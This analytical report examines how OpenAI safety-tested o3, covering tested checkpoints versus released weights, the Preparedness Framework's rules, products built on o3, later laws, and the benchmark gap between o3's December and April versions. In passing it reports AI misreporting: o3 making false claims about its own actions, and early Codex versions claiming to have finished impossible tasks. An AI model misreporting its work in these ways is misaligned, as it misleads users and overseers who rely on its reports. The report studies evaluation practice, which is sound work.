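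If these explanations are right, the behaviour comes from how OpenAI trained the whole o-series, and a few more days of training would probably not have removed it. The two snapshots may also have the same weights. So Transluce's finding probably applies to the released o3 when it has no code tool. It is weaker evidence about o3 in ChatGPT, where the model can run Python.

Transluce doesn't seem to have published a repeat of the test on the released snapshot, but there is weaker evidence that the problem persisted. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he loved the released model and used it for most of his queries, but that it lied. This is one user's impression, with no count of how often it happened. OpenAI's test of factual questions about people is also weak evidence. In that test, "o3" made up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1, but OpenAI didn't name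 the checkpoint, and the test covers false facts rather than false claims about the model's own actions.

Anyone with access to the API could settle the matter by running Transluce's conversations on o3-2025-04-16 before OpenAI removes that snapshot.

### What testers may publish

Testers can't freely publish what they find before a release, which partly explains the gap between access and results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from this period were confidential or needed OpenAI's approval, and that it had the final say on what went into system cards. Testers could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model.

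OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers. One excerpt treats unreleased models, "including versions and snapshots thereof", and everything they produce as confidential. The excerpts are illustrative and were published seven months after the o3 release, so the o3 testers may have signed different terms.

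Under terms like these, an early checkpoint of o3 stays confidential even after OpenAI releases o3. A tester needs approval to publish an early score next to the released model's score, although that comparison would show whether the early result still holds. OpenAI has understandable reasons for the rule. Outputs from unreleased models could reveal trade secrets, and readers could mistake a flaw in an old checkpoint for a flaw in the product.

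Confidentiality doesn't have to prevent testers from naming the version they tested. Transluce named its snapshot of o3, and Anthropic let Apollo publish a full comparison of two versions of Opus 4. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommended that outside reports describe the tested system in detail, including the model, reasoning setting, tools and safeguards. OpenAI's summaries of the Apollo and Pattern Labs tests of o3 don't give the checkpoint or the reasoning setting.

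## What the Preparedness Framework requires for a released model

OpenAI tested o3's safety under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework requires a set of automated tests before deployment, but OpenAI can run them on a related version of the model and doesn't have to test the exact weights it releases. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a later change is big enough to call for more testing.

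OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the first models launched under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. That version came out one day before o3, so OpenAI must have done most of its testing before publishing the rules.

### The High thresholds

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold when it would significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes.

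| Category | A model reaches High if it... | What OpenAI must then have in place |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
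| AI self-improvement | helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |

The consequences of an out-of-date test result would depend on the category. If OpenAI underestimated o3's biology capabilities because it tested an early checkpoint, it would have released the model without safeguards that its own policy requires. The same mistake in AI self-improvement would mean weaker security around the model, because security is the only requirement OpenAI lists for that category at High.

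All three thresholds describe effects in the world, which OpenAI has to infer from test scores. The wording leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgment. The biology threshold, for instance, doesn't specify how many novices would have to succeed or how much the model would have to improve their chances.

OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it considered that risk limited because such experts already know so much. Under the 2023 edition of the framework, help for experts counted as Medium. Version 2 dropped the Low and Medium levels, so "below High" now covers everything from a harmless model to one just short of the High threshold.

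In cybersecurity, one of OpenAI's reasons was that o3 did not "sufficiently succeed" in the professional-level hacking puzzles. It solved 59% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient.

### Which deployments the framework covers

The framework covers every deployment, new or updated, that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. A Safeguards Report describes the protections planned for a model and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

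- every frontier model that it plans to release, with o3 named as one of them
- an AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's own staff use it
- an existing model whose conditions of use change so much that the earlier report on it no longer reasonably applies, for instance because customers can now fine-tune it
- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one) "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

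The footnote to the last example is the most important passage for a model that changes after testing. Once OpenAI has found a model to be below High, versions that it fine-tunes, distills or quantizes from it "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the model's capabilities have increased significantly. Quantizing means storing the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run.

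The footnote is about safety measures, not tests. But OpenAI attached it to a rule about which models the framework covers, so the natural reading is that an ordinary fine-tuned version needs neither the safety measures nor the tests.

OpenAI would miss an unexpected increase in capability if it didn't test an update because nobody expected the update to be more capable. Running a short set of automated tests on every update would solve this problem with little effort, but the framework doesn't require it.

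OpenAI didn't have to write a Safeguards Report for o3 because the model was below High. A later product built on o3 therefore can't rely on such a report to avoid coverage under the framework. Its coverage depends on whether it has a plausible chance of reaching High. OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" in biology, so even a modest improvement on o3 might bring a product under the framework.

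### How OpenAI reaches a decision

The automated tests, or scalable evaluations, measure proxies for the dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. (Critical is the level above High, and it requires safeguards even during development.)

OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that it compares hacking scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework", but the framework contains no numerical thresholds for those scores. So outsiders know many of o3's scores but not how close they came to a threshold.

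*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, explains that the company relies on automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and the tests have to keep up. This is a good argument for automation, and also a reason to care about checkpoints, since a model can improve a lot between major training runs.

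Deep dives are slower investigations that check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. They can include red teaming by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside groups. OpenAI doesn't have to do one for every model, but the Safety Advisory Group can ask for one when it wants more evidence. OpenAI didn't say whether the group asked for one for o3. The work by METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs fits the description, whether or not OpenAI classified it as a deep dive.

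Before deployment, the results of the automated tests go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that the model is below High and recommend no further action. The group can depart from the scores because it also considers other evidence, including weaknesses in the tests. If it knew that a biology score came from an old checkpoint, it could give that score less weight. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the report on o3 labelled its scores by checkpoint.

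The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. So the people who judge whether a tested checkpoint is close enough to the released model all work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

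### Whether OpenAI must test the exact weights

Section 3.3 of the framework comes closest to such a requirement: "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations."

On a strict reading, OpenAI must test the exact model it deploys, and testing a related or earlier model isn't enough. On a looser reading, "model" means the o3 family, and testing any reasonably late version is enough. OpenAI doesn't define "model" or explain when a checkpoint becomes a new model.

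The rest of the document favours the looser reading. Section 3.2 covers incremental updates when their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. If every change to the weights created a new covered model, that condition would be pointless and the footnote about fine-tuned models would make little sense.

In Section 3.1, OpenAI says it wants the tests to "approximate the full capability" that an attacker could get out of "the deployment candidate model". The tested version should almost never refuse for safety reasons, which OpenAI notes "may require a separate model variant", so it doesn't have to be the candidate itself. A helpful-only model is one such variant, and its weights differ from the released model's. For a model with strong refusals, following the framework therefore usually means testing weights other than the released ones.

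Even the looser reading would sometimes require new tests. If OpenAI tested a checkpoint in February and then trained it for two more months on laboratory troubleshooting, it would have good reason to expect a significant improvement in biology. The April version would then need its own tests. But the framework sets no maximum age for a test and no maximum amount of training after it, so "prior to deployment" could mean the day before or half a year before.

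The word "checkpoint" appears once in the framework, in a passage about models that could be dangerous before release. For those models, OpenAI promises to select "an appropriate checkpoint during development" and apply the framework to it. This adds an early round of testing for some models but does not change which version OpenAI must test just before release.

OpenAI's account of o3 easily satisfies the looser reading of the rule. It would also satisfy the strict reading if the final round of testing included the whole suite and OpenAI released the launch candidate unchanged. Both are likely, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed them. No public evidence shows that the company broke the rule, though the rule is so permissive that it is easy to follow.

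Under the framework's text, OpenAI is more open to criticism over the tools and reasoning effort used in its tests than over the exact weights tested. Section 3.1 also calls for "the highest-capability tier of system settings" and the best available scaffolds, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. For several tests, OpenAI reported only results without browsing, mainly to keep o3 from looking up answers, although the released model can browse. However, Section 3.1 describes what OpenAI intends its tests to do, which is weaker than a promise about each test.

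In Section 5.2, OpenAI promises to publish "the scope of testing performed" for major deployments, along with its evaluations in each category, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other context about the model's development that was "decisive" in the decision. It may summarize or redact what it publishes. A list of checkpoints would fit under the scope of testing, but the text doesn't clearly require one. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* named its checkpoints, which is more than this section would have required.

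### Why a test gives only a lower bound

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do in real use. A model that solves a hacking puzzle by its own work has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have needed a better prompt, more attempts or better tools.

This complicates any claim that a model is below a threshold. Suppose the indicative threshold on some test were 70%. A score of 75% would be good evidence that the model had reached it. A score of 65% would establish only that the model can do at least that well, but OpenAI needs to know the highest score it could get. The company therefore has to estimate how much higher the model would have scored if testers had brought out its full ability, add that to the measured score, and check that the total is still below the threshold.

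The framework addresses this in one sentence: "We incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments." It sets no minimum margin and gives no method for choosing one. OpenAI also promises to follow new elicitation techniques and to reassess its tests as needed.

Testing an earlier checkpoint adds another unknown, because later training can make the model better or worse at some tasks. OpenAI's statement about lower bounds accounts for abilities the testers missed, which would put the model's true ability above its score, but not for changes from later training. An early score is therefore a lower bound for the checkpoint tested, but not necessarily for the released model.

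More attempts can reveal more of what a model can do. *22 posts tagged “o3”* (Willison, 2025) describes how, after o3 came out, the security researcher Sean Heelan used it to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux operating system. Heelan first tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about, which it found in 8 of 100 runs. When he gave the model more code, it found the new flaw in 1 of 100 runs.

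A test that allowed 12 attempts would have had about an 11% chance of catching a result that occurs once in 100 runs. Heelan's discovery doesn't mean o3 reaches the High threshold, because he chose the code, wrote the prompts and had to separate the real finding from many false ones. But it shows a real ability that a test could easily miss, even one run on the released model's weights.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with newer laws, is slightly more explicit about margins. It repeats the statement about lower bounds and mentions "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't say how large they should be. It also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule this out, which is a better response to a lower bound than waiting for a score to cross the threshold.

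### What the 2023 edition required

For most of o3's development, OpenAI's published policy was the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had stricter rules about when to test than the version that replaced it. OpenAI committed to testing often enough to notice any "non-trivial capability change", whether it came before, during or after training, and to running a new round of tests whenever "effective compute" had more than doubled. Effective compute is a measure of training that usually counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

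The "non-trivial" change in the older wording is a much lower threshold than the "unexpectedly significant" increase in version 2. It would have required OpenAI to retest after a modest improvement late in training. A test of an intermediate checkpoint would also be hard to describe as a test "after" training.

The beta edition also called for OpenAI to test versions of a model without safety measures, including ones fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, and then repeat the same tests on the model with its safety measures in place. OpenAI could release the model only if it scored Medium or below on the second round of tests.

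In version 2, OpenAI dropped that second round, calling it a "flawed approach" to checking safeguards. The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses a plain request in a test may still comply when an attacker rephrases it. But the second round was the closest thing in either version of the framework to a required test of the released model. OpenAI still ran some tests on o3 launch candidates with their refusals intact.

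Version 2 also weakened outside checks. The 2023 version called for independent third parties to audit OpenAI's test results, either by reproducing them or by reviewing the methods. An auditor could have confirmed which checkpoint produced each score. Under version 2, outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, and "when available and feasible". Version 2 also drops the monthly report that the 2023 version required for OpenAI's leadership and board.

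Even the beta edition of the framework didn't require OpenAI to test the exact weights it released. OpenAI says it tested o3 throughout training, which is consistent with that edition, but it published no testing schedule, so outsiders can't check whether it ran a new round of tests after each doubling of effective compute.

### Products built on o3

Within two months of releasing o3, OpenAI had launched three more products based on it and cut its price. Each time, OpenAI had reason to decide whether the April finding still applied.

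The first was Codex, a coding agent that runs on a model called codex-1. OpenAI made codex-1 by giving o3 further reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), published on 16 May, relies on the o3 card to assess codex-1's dangerous capabilities, arguing that the extra training improved coding style and safety "without substantially changing its frontier capability profile".

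As evidence, OpenAI cited codex-1's similar performance to the o3 "announced in December 2024" on SWE-bench and comparable measures. The comparison is odd because the December o3 is not the model that OpenAI released in April. SWE-bench tests programming, so it is relevant to AI self-improvement but provides almost no evidence about biology and little about hacking. The Safety Advisory Group also determined that codex-1 was below High in all three categories, but the addendum doesn't mention any other capability results that the group might have used.

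Codex-1 also shows how much a model's behaviour can change while its coding scores stay about the same. Early versions of Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI trained the model to admit failure, and the share of test cases in which it did so rose from 15% to 85%. So "similar performance" on a coding benchmark is weak evidence that two versions are alike in other ways.

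On 23 May, OpenAI (2025) published another addendum for the o3 version of Operator, a product that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI wrote that this model "inherits" o3's below-High levels. The model had received little additional training, some of it on safety data about when to refuse and when to ask the user for confirmation, and it had no built-in access to a coding environment.

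The only new capability result in the addendum was that Operator did worse than o3 on biology tests. OpenAI gave no scores and didn't say whether it had tested a version without refusals, so the extra safety training may have lowered the result by making Operator refuse questions it could answer. OpenAI reported no new capability tests for hacking or AI self-improvement, which the footnote about fine-tuned models allows. Operator has no coding environment, so it's reasonable to expect it to be a worse hacker than o3, but OpenAI didn't measure this.

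On 10 June OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Willison quoted Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, as saying of the model, "Not quantized. Weights are the same." Another employee credited the engineers who had made the model more efficient to run.

If Sanders was right, there was no new version to test. Even if OpenAI had quantized o3, its own footnote would ordinarily have let it rely on the April finding. His assurance therefore mattered more to customers worried about quality than to compliance with the framework.

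OpenAI sometimes changes a model after its release. Around the start of June, it replaced the snapshot of o4-mini with one meant to improve the length of its answers. According to its release notes, OpenAI withdrew the new snapshot on 6 June, less than a week later, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The episode shows that even a small update can have unintended effects, although the problem was with the model's behaviour and isn't evidence that o4-mini had become more capable.

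The hardest case is o3-pro, which OpenAI launched on the day of the price cut. OpenAI relied on the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same, and it mentioned no new tests of dangerous capabilities. If only the exact weights mattered, the o3 tests would cover o3-pro too.

The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. o3-pro thinks for longer than o3, and Willison noted that it cost ten times as much as the newly discounted o3, which suggests it uses far more computing time for each answer. The highest setting OpenAI tested in April may have been well below what customers could buy in June. OpenAI's tests were supposed to use the highest settings, so a higher one is a good reason to repeat them.

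It is less clear whether o3-pro was significantly more capable than o3. OpenAI reported that it consistently beat o3 on academic tests in mathematics, science and programming. The research group Epoch AI found almost no difference overall. In its *o3-pro*, both models score 147 on an index that combines many benchmarks. o3-pro did better at understanding long stories (97% against 89%) and slightly worse on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (59% against 61%).

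Based on these results, OpenAI could have made a reasonable case that o3-pro didn't need a new assessment, but it would have had to argue that the extra thinking time made little difference to dangerous capabilities. Saying that the model was the same doesn't show this. A quick run of the biology and hacking tests would have been more convincing.

OpenAI continued to carry findings over from one model to another. The *GPT-5-Codex system card* relied on the assessment of GPT-5 and treated the coding version as High in biology, like the original. Carrying over a High finding is cautious because the safeguards come with it. The practice is riskier when the finding is below High, since a mistake would leave the new product without safeguards it needs.

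### Laws that came later

The main laws on testing models like o3 took effect after its release, so they could not have governed the tests that OpenAI ran before April 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) on 29 September 2025.

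According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The National Law Review describes the deadline as at or before deployment and says the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

This duty, much like OpenAI's framework, depends on the size of the change. A substantially modified o3 would need a new report if the model were large enough for the law to apply, but a checkpoint with a few days of extra training probably wouldn't. Codex-1 would be harder to classify, since OpenAI gave it a new round of reinforcement learning but said its dangerous capabilities had hardly changed.

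The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with EU rules. Its safety chapter describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarizes the sequence as lighter tests at suitable points during development, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. This schedule allows tests on early checkpoints, but they can't replace the full assessment.

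OpenAI adopted these duties as its own rules in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI promises to update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because a model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training". Testing early checkpoints raises the same concern, although in this example the further training comes after the report rather than between the test and the release.

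OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, and it lists the release of an updated model as one possible trigger. Products like codex-1 or the o3 version of Operator would be obvious candidates for these tests. But the tests are optional, so OpenAI could skip them and still comply with this part of its policy if it judged an update too small to matter.

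## How the o3 of December 2024 differed from the o3 released in April 2025

Under OpenAI's framework and the newer laws, a changed model needs new tests only if the change is large enough. Outsiders can rarely measure how much a model changes before release, but they had a chance to with o3. OpenAI announced scores for o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a model with the same name almost four months later. ARC Prize tested both versions on the same puzzles, and both also have scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark.

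The released o3 scored lower than o3-preview on both the puzzles and FrontierMath. On the puzzles, o3-preview scored 76% in its cheaper configuration, while the released o3 scored at most 61%. On FrontierMath, OpenAI claimed over 25% in December and Epoch AI measured about 10% in April. The test conditions also changed, and on FrontierMath they could account for most of the gap.

### The ARC-AGI-1 scores

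Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every square is right.

The table gives results on the "semi-private" set, 100 unpublished puzzles that ARC Prize uses to detect models that are overfitted to the public ones.

| Version | Setting | Score | Answers returned |
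|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low compute (6 attempts per puzzle) | 75.7% | All |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High compute (1,024 attempts per puzzle) | 87.5% | All |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% | All |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% | 93 of 100 |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High effort | Not ranked | 37 of 100 |
| Released o3, June 2025 | High effort | 60.8% | Not stated |

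The "low" setting meant different things in December and April. For o3-preview, OpenAI told ARC Prize how many attempts to let the model make at each puzzle. The high setting used about 172 times as much compute as the low one. ARC Prize's token counts work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. For the released o3, the setting controls how long the model thinks. Comparing the two "low" scores, 75.7% for o3-preview and 41% for the released o3, therefore makes the change in the model look bigger than the evidence supports.

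A fairer comparison would use the released model at high effort, its best setting, but ARC Prize couldn't rank that setting in April because most of the runs failed to respond or timed out. The model got 82% of its 37 returned answers right, but ARC Prize found that these weren't a fair sample. Earlier answers were more often correct, and models using less compute also tended to fail the puzzles o3 left unanswered. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have been misleading too, since it would have given o3 a score of about 30%, below its own low-effort result.

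The high-effort score of 60.8% comes from ARC Prize's follow-up, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. This score is 21 points lower than the partial result from April, so ARC Prize was right to leave the partial result out of its ranking. The follow-up attributes the timeouts to ARC Prize's testing software, which requested each answer in a way that often timed out when a model thought for a long time.

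The released o3's best score was about 15 points below o3-preview's score at its lower-compute setting and about 27 points below its score at the higher-compute setting. With only 100 puzzles, luck could account for some of the 15-point gap.

ARC Prize also has a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which the released o3 scored under 3% at low and medium effort and 6.5% at high effort. In December, ARC Prize had estimated from early data that o3 might score under 30% on it even with high compute. Because that was a forecast, it can't be used to compare the two versions.

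### The five differences

ARC Prize listed five differences between o3-preview and the released o3, based largely on what OpenAI had told it.

The first difference is that the released o3 is a different model. ARC Prize gave no details about its size or design. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released model has a different architecture and is smaller overall, which seems to go further than ARC Prize did. According to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, ARC Prize wrote in a post that all the released "compute tiers" were smaller than the version it had tested. A smaller compute tier means less computing power for each answer, which doesn't require a smaller model.

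The released o3 also accepts images, whereas o3-preview handled only text. This could not have affected the puzzle scores directly, because the testers gave the models each grid as rows of numbers, one for each colour. The format can greatly affect scores, though. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the released o3 on 480 simpler puzzles of the same kind. At medium effort and without tools, it solved 77% when they came as text and 6% when they came as pictures. If ARC Prize had switched to pictures in April, the scores from the two tests could not have been used to compare the models.

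OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released o3 offers less computing time than o3-preview had used. Even at its cheaper setting, o3-preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize estimated that the released o3 cost 50 cents per puzzle at high effort, which would buy at most 62,500 output tokens even after the June price cut. The released model therefore used less than a fifth as many tokens.

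The fourth difference is the training data, which ARC Prize has described in two ways. In December it wrote that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the "Public Training set", and in April that the training had included 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset". The public training set contains 400 of the dataset's 1,000 puzzles, so the first description means 300 puzzles and the second could mean 750.

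The smaller figure is more likely, because ARC Prize's original wording was more specific, its headline result also referred to the public training set, and the April description reads like a loose summary of the original. If the larger figure were right, at least 350 of the puzzles used in training would have come from outside that set. That would cast doubt on o3-preview's December score of 82.8% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles at low compute, since the model might have seen most of them before. Training on the 300 puzzles wasn't cheating, because Chollet, who created the benchmark, had published them as training material.

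OpenAI said it did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize thought the model had probably still seen some of the material, which is widely available online.

Training on 300 ARC puzzles could raise a model's score without improving its general reasoning. Beger and colleagues asked the released o3 to state the rule it had used for each puzzle. With text input, medium effort and Python tools, about 28% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. Some of these rules relied on the numbers that represented colours, such as green (3) being greater than red (2). A model trained on ARC puzzles could learn many such shortcuts, though nobody has published a similar analysis of o3-preview.

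Finally, OpenAI tuned the released o3 for chat and other product uses. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said in April that the company had made the model faster, cheaper to run and more generally useful, and that its benchmark results might therefore differ from those in December. This tuning could affect puzzle scores by changing how the model formats its answers. Beger and colleagues found that models sometimes produced a grid in the wrong format, which counted as a failure, and that accepting other formats raised some text scores. They didn't test o3-preview, so it's unclear whether the released o3 makes this mistake more often than o3-preview did.

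ARC Prize's list may not be complete. In its release announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools, and had completely rebuilt its safety training data, adding new refusal examples for biological threats and malware. OpenAI didn't date this work, so the December version may already have included some of it. But both changes could affect safety test results much more than scores on ARC Prize's coloured-grid puzzles.

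### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a researcher hours to solve. In December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that other models scored under 2% and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that Epoch AI's own result for the released model, published on 18 April, was closer to 10%.

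Besides the 25% score, OpenAI had also published a lower one in December, which matched Epoch AI's result, according to TechCrunch. The 25% was probably the most OpenAI could get out of the model with a lot of computing time. If so, the December o3 under more ordinary conditions may have been about as good at these problems as the released one.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gap may exist because OpenAI used a better scaffold, more computing time, or a different set of problems. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could only guess at their set-up.

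The older problem set had 180 problems, and the one Epoch AI used in April had 290. A harder set could lower the score, but arithmetic suggests that this can't explain the whole drop. A score above 25% on the older set means that o3 solved more than 45 problems. If the larger set included all 180, solving the same ones again would have given o3 at least 15%, even if it had failed every new problem. Epoch AI left ten public problems out of the 290, so the minimum could be as low as 12%, which is still above the result it reported.

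Computing time is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI limits how many tokens a model can use on each problem, and in November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. The limit is now one million tokens, so in April 2025 it was probably about 100,000. At its cheaper setting, o3-preview averaged more than three times that per ARC puzzle. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it used on FrontierMath, but the word "aggressive" suggests a lot.

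Results for o3-mini show that a large gap can appear without a change of model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, compares OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini, using a Python tool, with Epoch AI's 11%. Both groups tested a model named o3-mini at high effort, yet the 21-point gap is larger than the one for o3. OpenAI's internal set-up was probably much better at getting answers out of o3-mini, and it may have been for o3 too.

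Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 main problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. This is a good reason to want an independent test, but it doesn't explain the drop very well. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, the released version would probably have benefited too, unless OpenAI had removed them from the training data in the meantime.

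On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 300 problems in the part of the benchmark that existed when o3 came out, it corrected 123 and removed 5. An error in a problem or its answer can make a correct solution count as wrong, so both o3 scores may be too low. The errors may also have affected the two problem sets differently. Neither score is directly comparable with results from the corrected version.

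### Other benchmarks

OpenAI's other results don't allow a direct comparison of the two versions. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the December o3 beat o1 by 22.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which could mean 22.8 percentage points or 22.8% more tasks. Beebom reported an absolute score of 69.1% for the released o3. OpenAI's April test covered 477 of the 500 tasks because the other 23 didn't run on its systems.

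In a later comparison by OpenAI, the released o3 scored 83.3% without tools on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and 95.2% with tools on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. OpenAI warned in April that AIME 2025 results with tools shouldn't be compared with results without them, because a computer makes the exam much easier. The same would apply to any December score on AIME 2024 from a run without tools. The released model's two scores are also so close to the maximum that they leave little room to see an improvement.

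Even a change to the system prompt can affect a model's score. On the day of the release, OpenAI corrected o3's results on CharXiv and MathVista, two tests of reasoning about images, because its original runs hadn't included such a change.

### How much of the gap comes from the weights

The weights changed between the two versions, because training on ARC puzzles and tuning for chat both alter a model's weights. Adding the ability to use images probably changed them too, unless o3-preview already had that ability and OpenAI had switched it off.

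It is much harder to say how many points o3 lost on the puzzles because of the new weights. Beger and colleagues cite ARC Prize's April analysis and still write that the reasons for the gap "are not known". They are right, because the analysis lists the differences between the versions but doesn't measure the effect of any of them.

Computing time accounts for at least some of the 15-point gap between the two models. Going from 6 attempts per puzzle to 1,024 raised o3-preview's score by almost 12 points with the same weights. ARC Prize describes this technique as making several attempts in parallel and choosing an answer by vote or some other form of consensus. Going from one attempt to six may also have helped o3-preview a lot, but ARC Prize didn't publish a score for a single attempt, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both models had the same number of attempts.

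The o3-pro result is some evidence that computing time alone doesn't explain the difference, because o3-pro's extra thinking time didn't raise its score above that of o3 at high effort. However, o3-pro cost $4.16 per puzzle, whereas o3-preview's cheaper run would have cost about $26 at the same price per token, so o3-pro may not have had enough computing time to catch up.

I suspect that computing time and training on ARC puzzles together explain most of the gap, and that product tuning explains less of it. OpenAI has confirmed the first two, and both would raise o3-preview's score on this test. But there is no good way to tell how many points each added.

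Two experiments would help clarify how the models differed. In one, testers would give the released o3 six attempts at each puzzle and combine the answers as OpenAI did in December, which would show how much the extra attempts raise the score. OpenAI would first need to explain how it combined the answers. In the other, testers would run a December o3 that had never trained on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize mentioned such a model in its December post and said it had not yet tested it. If OpenAI already had that model, there were at least two versions of o3 in December, and the FrontierMath score may not have come from the version that solved the puzzles.

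There is little reason to attribute the gap in FrontierMath scores to different weights. OpenAI's lower December score already matched the April result, and the gap between OpenAI's tests and Epoch AI's was even larger for o3-mini. These scores don't show that the released o3 is worse at mathematics than the December one, though it could still be somewhat worse.

### Limits of the comparison

Both benchmark scores fell. For a safety test, a later drop in ability is less worrying than a rise, because the old result would overstate the risk from the released model.

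Still, o3 did not become less capable in every way. Between December and April it gained image input, and OpenAI was optimizing it for practical work. A model that can look at a photograph of laboratory equipment could help someone troubleshoot a procedure, even if it is worse at ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles. Neither that benchmark nor FrontierMath measures this kind of ability.

The difference between the December and April versions is also a poor guide to how much the safety-tested checkpoints differed from the released model, because OpenAI had 117 days between the announcement and the release to change o3. It had much less time to change the launch candidates and the near-final checkpoints that the image red teamers tested, though a short period of training can still change a model a lot if it targets a specific skill.

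The comparison would matter more for anyone outside OpenAI who tested o3 around the time of the announcement. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was then giving access to a small number of safety and cybersecurity researchers. If any of them tested the December version, their results need the same caution as ARC Prize's first scores. METR's "earlier checkpoints" could also date from that period.

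## How large a difference between checkpoints the tests could detect

On 100 ARC-AGI puzzles, the released o3 scored about 15 points lower than o3-preview. A smaller change might have gone unnoticed, because with 100 puzzles two equally good models will differ by 10 points or more about one time in six. Many of OpenAI's safety tests of o3 had about 100 items or fewer.

### Comparing two scores

A test score is an estimate. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result, and so would a second attempt at the same tasks. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences. For the difference between two independent scores, p₁ on n₁ tasks and p₂ on n₂ tasks, it is

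SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

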